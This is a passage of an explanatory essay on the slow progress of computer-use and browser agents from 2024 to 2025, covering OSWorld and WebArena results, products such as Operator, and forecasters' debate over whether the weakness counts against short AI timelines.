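# The slow progress of computer-use and browser agents as evidence against short AI timelines

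## What computer-use agents are and why forecasters watched them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent opens menus, clicks, scrolls and types in the same software that people use. The windows, buttons and menus of that software are its graphical user interface, or GUI. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser.

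Anthropic released an early agent of this kind as a public beta in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a product called Operator. These agents had commercial appeal because much of modern work happens on computers. Until then, developers had mostly built special tools to fit the model, but Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* presents screen control as a way to fit the model to programs that already exist. Forecasters were interested in the agents as a sign of broader AI progress. In 2024 and 2025 computer-use agents often failed at chores that take a person a few minutes, while other AI systems were reaching medal standard in mathematics, and some observers took the contrast as a clue to how far off more general AI was.

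### One task, step by step

OSWorld is a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for computer use. One of its tasks starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reproduces this task in a review of the benchmark.

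The model takes in text and images and outputs only text, so it needs a program around it, called the scaffold, to operate the computer. The scaffold feeds the model observations, runs its actions, and sets its tools and step limit. Here the scaffold takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then an action, such as a left click on the second-to-last thumbnail in the strip of slides. The scaffold performs the click and takes a new screenshot, which should now show that slide highlighted. The next actions might be to click the last thumbnail while holding Shift, click the Slide menu, and click the entry for duplicating, with a new screenshot after each. Once the copies appear, the model saves the file and declares the task finished. Each click, keystroke command or tool call is one step, and the complete attempt is a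 rollout.

*ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training such agents, prints a real rollout from the same program, in which the user wants Impress to save automatically every three minutes. In the first step, the model outputs a description of the action, clicking the Tools menu in the top bar, and the coordinates 251, 68. In the next step, it selects the Options entry at the bottom of the open menu, at 268, 467. Grounding is the task of turning each description into coordinates by finding the exact place on the screen that the action refers to.

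An agent can have the right plan and still click the wrong spot. In *OSWORLD*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 550 failed attempts by agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. They found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, even where the agent had written out correct and detailed steps. One bad click tended to lead to others, since it might open an unrelated window and leave the agent to recover from a state it had not planned for. Anthropic says that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical for the first version of its computer use.

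Besides taking screenshots, an agent can read the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen kept by the operating system, or the DOM, a similar structure for web pages. *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its browser agent, describes a scaffold that returns the page as a list of labelled elements, so a link called "Getting started" might be ref_2. The model can then ask for a click on ref_2 without finding the link in an image. Drawing surfaces, embedded video and remote desktops often have no useful entry in the tree, so the model goes back to using coordinates there. Trees can also be very long. In OSWorld, the raw version ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Even after Xie and colleagues filtered it, fitting about 90% of observations required allowing 6,000 tokens for each.

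Anthropic's *Computer use tool* relies only on screenshots and coordinates for work on a whole desktop. The agent sees nothing between screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears briefly.

A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, so the scaffold's settings affect the result too. Xie and colleagues gave the model its three most recent observations and actions as memory and stopped each attempt after 15 steps. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, reports that success rose as the agent was allowed more steps. Step limits are also hard to compare across years. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the model can return several actions in one response, and the scaffold runs them in order until one fails, so a limit of ten responses may now permit well over ten steps.

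The tools available also affect how much of a task is screen control. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) extends the benchmark with functions that an agent can call directly, and its version of the slide task specifies the order of the copies. The agent there did nearly all the work through function calls: two to count the slides, four to duplicate a slide at a numbered position, and one to save. It needed several tries to put the copies in the right place, but it could not misclick a thumbnail. Some researchers count this as computer use. *Computer Use*, an essay by yusu, an academic who works on these agents, defines them broadly enough to include command lines and direct calls to other programs. The dispute about timelines was mainly about the narrower skill of working through a graphical interface, so results that mix function calls with screen control are harder to interpret.

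### How a benchmark scores a task

An OSWorld task begins with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset to a saved state. A configuration file lists the documents to download and the programs to open, so the agent often starts with work already in progress. When the agent finishes or runs out of steps, a script fetches whatever the agent was supposed to change (a saved presentation, a browser's cookies, a settings file) and compares it with the expected result.

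Xie and colleagues formally describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process. When the machine is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals only part of that state, since a screenshot does not show the contents of every file. The agent then chooses an action $a_t$, which produces a new state $s_{t+1}$ and a new observation. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end, with values below 1 for partial success. Thirty of the original 369 tasks are impossible, typically because the user wants a feature the program lacks, and the agent earns the reward on those tasks by declaring failure.

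The checking script inspects only the final state, so an agent can use any method to reach it. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks in a terminal alone, and that in another 30% or so it can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, a person would fill a spreadsheet's blank cells in the spreadsheet program, while a model can write a few lines of code that edit the file. The checking scripts can also accept bad results. In one task, the user complains that the cells are too big and wants to zoom out a little, but the script accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%.

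Most of the tasks are short. The students who served as the human baseline took a median of 112 seconds per task, and Epoch AI cites an analysis in which most tasks need fewer than ten actions. The best model in the 2024 paper still completed only about one task in eight, compared with nearly three in four for the students.

### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. Early examples are OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. These models write a long chain of intermediate text in which they can try an approach and go back if it fails. yusu describes this as a search in which the model uses knowledge from its earlier training to pick promising directions and the written chain to explore them. OpenAI soon applied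 the technique to computer use. Its January 2025 agent combines the vision of an existing model, GPT-4o, with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and it reasons in writing about current and past screenshots before it acts.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score instead of text to imitate. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check of the result, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. The developer gives the model a problem, has it produce a batch of attempts, checks each one, and adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's published method compares each attempt's score with the batch average. If two of eight attempts are right, and right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and is reinforced, while each wrong one is 0.25 below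 and is discouraged (DeepSeek also rescales these differences by their spread). If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, because the check covers only the final result.

Mathematics and programming suit this procedure unusually well. Developers can check a competition answer against the known one, or run a program's tests, and get a clear pass or fail, usually within moments and at almost no cost. They can also collect many such problems. The work is all in text, which language models have practised on most, and the rules don't change from one problem to the next. yusu contrasts these formal systems with websites, each of which follows its designer's own habits: one shop requires a login before the delivery address, while another takes payment first and creates the account afterwards.

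Every part of the procedure takes more resources for computer use. Each rollout occupies a running machine and produces a stream of images. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues spent about one hour of labour per task on the starting state and about two on the check. Once the check exists, though, it runs automatically, and developers can train on tasks built in the same way. In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies building practice environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. So the method did extend to computer use, but it was much less clear how much it would achieve there, or how soon.

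### What the forecasters disagreed about

The progress of reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025 encouraged some forecasters to expect that within a few years AI would do most intellectual work as well as people can (AGI), or at least automate AI research. These forecasts are called short timelines. One of the best known, *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman programmers and then speed up the research that produces their successors. By the summer of 2025, AI systems from several laboratories had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

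Weak computer use was a reason to doubt short AI timelines. A remote worker's job runs through email, browsers, spreadsheets and company portals, and a system that can't reliably complete a checkout form can't yet take over that job, however well it does at mathematics. Computer use also gave both sides something specific to predict. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, told Patel that they expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. Their benchmark was a tax return. The agent would search the user's email and orders, write to people for missing invoices, sort out the business expenses, ask for approval in doubtful cases and submit the form. In a June essay, Patel (2025) bet against them and gave even odds that an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. He considered models' inability to learn on the job a larger obstacle, but treated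 computer use as a separate one.

Others shared the doubt to varying degrees. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed computer use among the things agents would have to master before anyone could employ them like an intern (quoted in Willison 2025). yusu thought agents might "kind of work" for years without real autonomy. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed that trouble with the details of computer use was holding agents back more than any lack of intelligence, but thought anyone who put in the work could solve much of it quickly.

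The two camps were sometimes closer on computer use than their headline dates suggest. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied to Patel that his median for an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI-driven research feeds on itself, had moved to 2028, a year later than his median when he wrote the scenario. He expected superhuman programming by early 2028 and thought this was roughly equivalent to Patel's tax milestone, so their forecasts for that milestone were less than a year apart. But he expected automated research to solve the remaining problems within the same year, while Patel thought that learning on the job could take until 2032.

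The weakness of the agents of 2024 and 2025 can be interpreted in three ways. It may show the limit of the new training, whose gains would then stay in domains where answers are easy to check. Computer use may instead be following the same path as mathematics and coding, about two years behind. Or the weakness may matter little to short timelines, because automating AI research depends far more on code and the command line than on using a graphical interface.

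## The record of 2024 and 2025

### OSWorld in April 2024

When OSWorld came out in April 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of its 369 tasks, and human testers completed 72.36%. Xie and colleagues took many of these ordinary tasks from forums, video tutorials and how-to sites, and set them in programs such as Chrome, Thunderbird, LibreOffice and GIMP. Of the tasks, 268 need only one program and 101 require moving between several. The testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used the programs before, so a practised office worker would probably have scored higher.

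The agent that scored 12.24% was GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, without screenshots. Agents that worked from screenshots alone scored at most 5.80%. A program that declared failure on every task without trying would have scored 8.1%, because 30 of the tasks were impossible. Xie and colleagues noticed that a Gemini model with only screenshots tended to declare failure quickly, which earned it some credit on the impossible tasks.

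Misclicking was the most common error, occurring in three quarters of failures. But an attempt can contain several errors, so more accurate clicking alone would not necessarily have prevented those failures. The GPT-4 result suggests that agents had many other problems, because that agent failed about seven tasks in eight even though the accessibility tree gave it coordinates for the elements it might click.

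Another problem was that agents did not know the software well. One agent, asked to reduce a picture's brightness in GIMP, did not know which menu held the setting and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Another, asked to centre a document's title, selected irrelevant words and opened irrelevant menus. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, wrote sensible plans but treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it, and confused column B of a spreadsheet with column C. On web pages, agents left pop-ups open and were distracted by advertisements.

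Simple changes to the screen also made the agents fail much more often. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their GPT-4V agent did relatively well, succeeding about 50% of the time, and changed the screen before the agent started. They moved or shrank the program's window, or covered the desktop with unrelated programs, and a person would hardly notice some of these changes. The agent's success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%.

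The same kind of agent also failed most short tasks. It completed 16.78% of the tasks that took a student less than a minute, 13.12% of those that took one to three minutes, and 4.59% of the longer ones. The students completed 84.91%, 81.08% and 49.57%. Both did worse on longer tasks, but the agent failed about five out of six of the shortest ones, so difficulty sustaining long tasks can't have been the main explanation in 2024.

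The results contained one hint of the later contrast with coding. The students' success rate stayed between about 70% and 75% in every category of task, while the agents' varied widely. GPT-4o, given both screenshots and the accessibility tree, completed 41.67% of tasks on the operating system itself but only 6.16% of those in office programs. Agents did best on tasks they could complete by typing commands. One extracted the subtitles from a video by opening a terminal next to the media player and running two commands. According to Xie and colleagues, the tasks that agents found easier than people did included monitoring the processor for 30 seconds and forcing a program to close.

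### From Claude to ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released computer use on October 22, 2024, as a feature of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and says the model had difficulty with scrolling, dragging and zooming. It also says several companies were already trying the feature on tasks of dozens or even hundreds of steps, and that Anthropic expected rapid improvement.

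Using only screenshots, the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld with the standard limit of 15 steps. The next best screenshot-only system scored 7.8%. Anthropic then raised the limit to 50 steps and tuned the prompt, and the score rose to 22%. Because both changed at once, the figures don't show how much the extra steps contributed.

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* breaks the two results down by category. Success in professional programs (GIMP and the code editor VS Code) rose from 24.5% to 40.8%, and in office programs from 7.7% to 17.9%. Success on tasks that cross several programs rose only from 7.9% to 10.9%, although the students had found them no harder than the rest. On operating-system tasks the score fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, but this is probably noise, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 34% to 74% and 22% to 61%). The overall scores are uncertain by about four points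 either way.

OpenAI's Operator followed on January 23, 2025. Its model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, 16 points above Claude's better result from three months earlier, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a default limit of 200 steps, four times what Anthropic had allowed. OpenAI also told the model the computer's password and moved the desktop's dock from the left side of the screen to the right, which it found helped slightly.

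The benchmark prompt gave the model full authority to act and told it not to ask for confirmation, because nobody would be watching. The product, Operator, was meant to ask before submitting an order or sending an email, required the user to supervise on sensitive sites, and declined banking transactions. So the benchmark measured unsupervised work, although OpenAI was selling something closer to a supervised assistant.

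OpenAI also published Operator's results on a few everyday prompts, each run ten times. The agent succeeded every time at creating a shopping list in the to-do program Todoist and at building a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits. It succeeded three times in ten at finding a townhouse in Seattle that met conditions on size, price and energy efficiency, and four times in ten at formatting a short text in an online editor. OpenAI attributed the last result to imprecise text editing and to an interface unlike those in the model's training.

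Operator's success also depended on how the prompt was worded. Two prompts were for the same task, finding a London concert hall for 150 people, for a full day, under a certain price, with parking and wheelchair access. When the prompt gave the closing time and suggested looking in the site's filters, Operator succeeded eight times in ten. Without those hints, it succeeded three times in ten. OpenAI picked its examples to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so an average over them would mean little, but they show that the same agent could be perfectly reliable at one chore and hopeless at another that a user would consider about equally hard.

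On May 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, but developers using the agent through OpenAI's API kept the old version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025) reports that the OSWorld score rose from 38.1% to 42.9%, while the score on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, rose from 12.3% to 62.2%. It also reports OpenAI's remark that limitations of the automatic grading hid part of the OSWorld gain, which could be closer to 20 percentage points. A sceptic can fairly cite the 4.8-point gain as evidence that better reasoning did little for screen control if they include OpenAI's remark.

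OpenAI's last launch in this run was ChatGPT agent, on July 17, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a model that can choose among a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal and direct connections to services such as Gmail. In effect, OpenAI no longer limited the agent to a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI had also noticed that many requests to Operator were research questions better suited to deep research, its report-writing tool. The new product combined the two.

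ChatGPT agent did better on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 spreadsheet-editing problems from real-world scenarios, when it could edit the spreadsheet file directly. It scored 45.5% with direct access and 35.3% overall, while people scored 71.3%. OpenAI graded its runs in LibreOffice on a Mac, whereas the original evaluation used Excel on Windows, but the two scores for GPT-4o were within two points of each other.

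### The OSWorld series and its break in July 2025

The scores on the original tasks line up as follows.

| Date | Agent | OSWorld score | Step limit | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | 15 | Accessibility tree |
| April 2024 | Best screenshot-only agent (Gemini Pro Vision) | 5.80% | 15 | Screenshots |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 14.9% | 15 | Screenshots |
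| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded, tuned prompt | 22.0% | 50 | Screenshots |
| January 2025 | Operator (GPT-4o-based) | 38.1% | 200 | Screenshots |
| May 2025 | Operator (o3-based), as reported by VentureBeat | 42.9% | Not given | Screenshots |
| July 28, 2025 | *Revised tasks: OSWorld-Verified begins* | | | |
| For comparison | Students | 72.36% | None | The screen |

On July 28, 2025, Xie and colleagues released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. They repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty, moved the testing to cloud machines so that a full run took under an hour, and reran a range of models themselves under uniform settings. They asked developers to compare new results only with these new figures. OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which all build agents that the benchmark ranks, were among those who sent in corrections. Taking corrections from these companies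 was a sensible way to find broken tasks, because they had studied the failures most closely, but they had much more reason to report checks that were too strict than checks that were too lenient.

The revision also let testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and often failed to start. This has little effect on scores, since dropping them would have raised Operator's 38.1% by less than a point even if it had failed all eight. The repaired tasks could make a larger difference, but we can't tell how large without scores for the same agent on both versions. An increase from a score above the line in the table to one on OSWorld-Verified therefore reflects both progress in the agents and changes in the test.

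### Browser benchmarks

Agents scored higher on benchmarks made for browser use. WebArena has 812 tasks, built from 241 templates, on privately hosted copies of common kinds of website: a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, a code repository and a map. The tasks are easier than OSWorld's. When Xie and colleagues had their students try 100 of them, the students took a median of 35 seconds and succeeded 88% of the time. OpenAI cites a human score of 78.2% for WebArena, so "human level" can differ by about ten points depending on who took the test.

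Operator's first model scored 58.1% on WebArena, one percentage point above the best earlier agent built specifically for web browsing, which had reached 57.1%. The gain looks much larger in OpenAI's comparison with the best earlier agent that worked through a general screen, mouse and keyboard, which scored 36.2%. The main advance was that a general method had caught up with specialised ones.

OpenAI also helped Operator by adding a list of tips to the prompt for each WebArena site, a practice it adapted from earlier research. The tips for the shop's administration pages explain where to find all the customer reviews, how to add a new colour or size to a product, and that one menu looks like a drop-down list but isn't one and will stay open after a click. A new employee would learn much the same things in the first week. yusu argues that such quirks, which differ from site to site, are a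 large part of what makes computer use hard. A score achieved with such tips will overstate how well the agent would do on a site that nobody had prepared it for.

VentureBeat reports that the o3-based Operator scored 62.9% on WebArena, compared with 48.1% for the earlier model. OpenAI had published a score of 58.1% for the earlier model in January, so either the 48.1% is an error or OpenAI retested that model under other conditions. The gain from January to May was 4.8 points using OpenAI's January figure and 14.8 using VentureBeat's. OpenAI said in July that ChatGPT agent did better still.

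WebVoyager tests agents on live websites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. Operator scored 87.0%, matching the best specialised browsing agent. OpenAI gave it no site-specific tips this time and described most of the tasks as relatively simple. The grading was weaker than WebArena's because live pages change, so fixed answers soon go out of date. OpenAI had GPT-4o judge whether each attempt succeeded, and removed 35 tasks that no longer worked. The company warned that scores might not be directly comparable with earlier results, which came from different dates and excluded different tasks.

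People who tried these agents did not find them nearly ready for use, despite a score of 87% on live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?*, a 2025 paper, introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live sites, and found that web agents did worse than earlier claims had suggested when people judged the outcomes. After the release of ChatGPT agent, yusu, who worked on the paper, put agents at about 30% to 60% across OSWorld, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, and judged that many unsupervised uses need about 95%. He added that most of the benchmark tasks were far simpler than what real users would want done.

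### Sixteen groceries

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a sense of what such scores meant in daily life. In Operator's launch video, an OpenAI employee showed the agent a handwritten list of five grocery items and had it order them. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) describes trying the same task in June with 16 items, marked on the checklist he uses for his own shopping. By then Operator ran on o3.

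Operator made its first mistakes before it began shopping. When asked to list the ticked items, it included five that had no tick, read "(5)" after bananas as 15, and missed the Cheerios. Lee had it correct the list. It then opened the website of his nearest Harris Teeter supermarket without error and put 13 of the 16 items in the cart, leaving out pineapple, onions and pasta sauce.

The second attempt went worse. The site logged the agent out partway through. After Lee logged it back in, it grew increasingly confused and wrongly reported that some items were unavailable for delivery. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same items by hand in less than four minutes. He also tried Anthropic's agent and one from the Chinese startup Manus, and both did worse than Operator.

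This is one person with one shop, and the errors with the ticks come more from reading an image than from using a website. It is still useful alongside the benchmarks. The first attempt would score 13 out of 16, or 81%, with partial credit for each part of the task, but zero under binary completion, which counts only tasks finished in full. Zero is closer to the attempt's value to a shopper, who would have to go through the whole list again to find the three missing items. The lost login is also a kind of interruption that is rare in test environments but common on real sites.

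### Coding and mathematics in the same months

The October 2024 release allows a direct comparison because Anthropic also tested the model on code. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and lets it search, edit and run the code. The model can't see the tests used for grading, which came with the human programmers' fix. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems, compared with 33.4% for its predecessor and 45.2% for the previous leader.

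So one model could repair about half of a set of real software faults, which takes a trained programmer, but complete about a fifth of a set of chores that students finished in a couple of minutes each. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the difficulty of each benchmark depends on which tasks its makers chose. The contrast still holds because almost anyone who uses a computer can do most of the OSWorld chores with a little practice, while very few people can fix a bug in an unfamiliar Python project.

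Anthropic's results on a third benchmark, TAU-bench, help to narrow down the cause. The model plays a customer-service agent that talks with a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and looks up or changes records by calling functions. The upgraded Sonnet resolved 69.2% of the retail cases and 46.0% of the harder airline cases. Much like office work, these tasks involve several steps, rules to remember and actions that change a database. The model did considerably better on them than on OSWorld, where it had to act by clicking, so its weakness in late 2024 had a good deal to do with using the screen and less to do with carrying out a sequence of actions.

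This model was not yet strong at mathematics, solving 16.0% of the problems from a 2024 American high-school competition. Striking results in mathematics came with the reasoning models of 2025. ChatGPT agent, using a terminal and a browser, solved 27.4% of FrontierMath problems, which OpenAI says often take expert mathematicians hours or days. (OpenAI had access to most of the private problems in the set.) The same announcement includes the spreadsheet results, in which the agent scored about 26 points below ordinary human performance. A single product therefore showed the contrast that sceptics pointed to in the summer of 2025.

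### Low scores and slow gains

People who cited computer use against short timelines tended to claim both that agents were bad at it and that they were improving slowly. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Even after its o3 upgrade, Operator reportedly scored 42.9% on the original OSWorld tasks, about 30 points below students new to the software, and Lee's trial suggests that everyday use was harder than the benchmark. An agent that matched the students would still have failed more than a quarter of short tasks and fallen well short of the 95% that yusu had in mind.

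The second claim fits the same record much less well. Between April 2024 and January 2025, the best OSWorld score from screenshots alone rose from 5.80% to 38.1%, more than a sixfold increase in nine months. Part of that came from raising the step limit from 15 to 200, but with the limit fixed at 15, the score still rose from 5.80% to 14.9% in the six months to October 2024. The pattern looks similar within Anthropic's models. From Claude 3 Opus to the upgraded Sonnet, the OSWorld score at 15 steps rose from 2.42% to 14.9%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22.2% to 49.0%. Computer use gained fewer points than coding but more in proportion, partly because its score started close to zero.

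Two comparisons do show slow progress. On WebArena, specialised agents had reached 57.1% before Operator existed, and the o3-based version of Operator scored 62.9% in May 2025. On OSWorld, Operator's reported score rose by less than five points in the four months between its two models. Someone who began paying attention when Operator came out in January 2025 would have seen large promises followed by a modest upgrade and a disappointing summer. But four months is a short time to infer a trend from, and given OpenAI's remark about the grading, the true gain may not have been small.

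A forecast depends far more on how fast agents improve than on how well they work at a given time. An agent that completes 40% of tasks is of little use, whether it will complete 45% or 90% a year later, and Lee's half-hour of grocery shopping would have looked the same in either case. Lee wrote that the flaws would get fixed, but he doubted whether people would want such agents even then. yusu did expect progress to be hard, citing the differences between websites, the unwritten knowledge that people bring to their work and the limits of current training methods. None of these reasons depends on scores having risen slowly in 2024 and 2025.

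## The sceptics' case: reasoning gains stay where answers are cheap to check

The sceptics doubted short timelines mainly because they expected reinforcement learning to work less well, or at least much later, on tasks that involve a screen, a long series of actions and unwritten knowledge about what the user wants. Some thought this would delay progress by a few years, while others took it as a sign that models lacked a basic ability to learn.

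### Patel's bet on a tax return

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic forecast that agents would handle tax returns by the end of 2026. Patel (2025) gave three reasons for betting against this forecast in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, while noting that he was not an AI researcher.

One reason was that the rollouts were long. An agent learning a two-hour task has to work for two hours before its success can be checked. It also has to process images or video throughout, which takes more computing power than text.

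He also pointed to the shortage of data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already put online, but no comparable record exists of people using computers. Patel quoted an analogy from Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and in which he has invested: training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980 would have failed for lack of data, even with enough computing power. He thought there might be ways around the shortage. Models might already learn a good deal from text about how interfaces work, or those that write code well might generate millions of toy interfaces to practise on. But he had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data.

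Patel's last reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning models is easy to describe, yet by his count two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. He expected computer use to be harder than mathematics and code, because it has less data and models have had much less practice with the medium.

Patel himself gives even odds that by 2028 an agent will be able to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, which is a somewhat larger job than the one in the forecast. He based the date on language models, which took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Computer use in mid-2025 seemed to him to be at the GPT-2 stage, and he thought business taxes would need the equivalent of GPT-4. Four years from mid-2025 would be 2029, so his date assumes slightly faster progress. He expected impressive demonstrations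 in 2026 and 2027 and said they would not count against him.

These obstacles are all reasons to expect a delay. More computing power, recorded data or engineering would ease each of them, and Patel's date is only about two years after the one he disputed.

### Skills taught one at a time

Six months later, Patel (2025) made a stronger claim in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based on the practice environments that AI companies were buying to teach models to use browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so a system that does must be missing something important.

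He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of an earlier era of AI, in which programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules. Companies now pay experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers, then train models to reproduce the reasoning. The need for so much effort moved Millidge slightly towards longer timelines.

Patel's best illustration comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one lab's way of preparing slides, and then another for the lab's next small task, when a new employee would simply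 learn both.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that teaching a model a skill once and then copying the model is more efficient than having every copy learn the skill at work. He agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The second is that this laborious training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher would not need lessons in making PowerPoint slides, so the companies' spending on such lessons suggests that they don't expect this solution soon.

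The spending is weak evidence for that last point. AI companies have customers who want help with slides and spreadsheets now, and a company that expected to automate research within three years would still want the revenue in the meantime.

### A modern Moravec's paradox

yusu places the problem in a longer history. In 1966, a group at MIT gave undergraduates a summer project to write a program that could describe the objects in an image. Computers already proved theorems and played decent checkers, so this seemed manageable, but image captioning took until the 2010s to become good. The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that computers easily reach adult performance on intelligence tests and board games, and struggle to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. For yusu, medal-standard mathematics alongside failures at ordinary web chores is a modern version of Moravec's paradox.

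Part of his explanation is that every interface works differently. An issue in GitHub is a ticket in Jira and a card in Trello. Some sites divide a list into pages, and others keep loading more as the user scrolls. The screen also shows only part of the program behind it, so an agent has to work out and follow hidden rules, such as what a site requires before it will accept an order.

An agent also lacks personal context. People ordering groceries know which brands they like and when they would rather save money on a generic one. Writing all this down would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people often can't state a preference until they see the options. Agents lack tacit knowledge too, such as which approvals a purchase needs at a particular company. yusu's extreme case is Amazon's cloud console, whose hundreds of services combine into thousands of workflows. He and Patel both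 doubt that a general agent could acquire such knowledge without a long period of learning on the job.

The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. This fits computer use less well, because people didn't evolve to use computers. The explanation can apply only to the abilities that computer use relies on, such as perception and keeping track of a changing situation. People may also find interfaces easy because designers fit them to human eyes and habits, which has little to do with evolution.

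In a podcast debate about AI timelines with Barnett, who also worked at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argued that evolution has probably optimised a skill if nearly everyone has it to a similar degree. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting software improvements as extra computation, to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. People's brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have optimised chess skill much. Everyday competence varies less between people, so he expects it to be harder for AI. He calls this a tendency and accepts that it has counterexamples.

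### Erdil and Karpathy on agency

In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that current agents couldn't even book a flight properly. He thought they probably would by the end of that year, but that this wouldn't mean much, because booking flights is a small part of anyone's job. Patel objected that other computer work consists of things like booking flights. Erdil answered that everything a person does consists of moving parts of the body, and that the hard part is combining the movements. He expected AI that could do any remote job around 2045. His co-founder at Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu, expected it about five years earlier.

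Erdil was struck by how little models' knowledge helped them to act. Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the game Pokémon Red, having read many guides to it, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. Barnett, whose timelines were much shorter, had seen the same problem while using Operator for routine tasks. It kept returning to the same content, and it sometimes couldn't find the next page when the button wasn't labelled "next", though he thought a language model could have told him what to click.

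Another of Erdil's examples is a text-only puzzle by Colin Fraser, who documents the limits of language models. The model works at a command line with a numbered set of files, one of which contains a password while the rest are empty. It is told that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random, spending a dollar from their budget on each command. The task is short and a program could score it instantly, so the models' weakness as agents did not come only from difficulty with images or a lack of automatic checks.

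Andrej Karpathy's view comes from having tried computer use too early. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel about a project in OpenAI's first years that trained an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent began by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Karpathy concluded that developers needed the language model first. Agents now have one, which makes his story partly encouraging, though he thought other pieces might still be missing.

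Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning because it gives a long attempt a single score and then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. He compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. However, his example was a mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning had worked very well in mathematics despite the noise. The criticism is stronger for computer use only because the attempts are longer.

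Karpathy expected agents to take about a decade to mature. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was saying agents had made his work and home life more convenient, with a turning point in December. December was only two months after the interview with Patel.

### The argument as premises

Together, these people come close to making the following argument, though none of them puts it exactly this way and they would weigh its parts differently.

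1. The fast gains of 2024 and 2025 came from training on problems whose answers a program can check cheaply.
2. Computer use gives training a slower, costlier and sparser signal, and far less data to start from.
3. Skill in one domain carries over poorly to others, so developers have to train each one separately.
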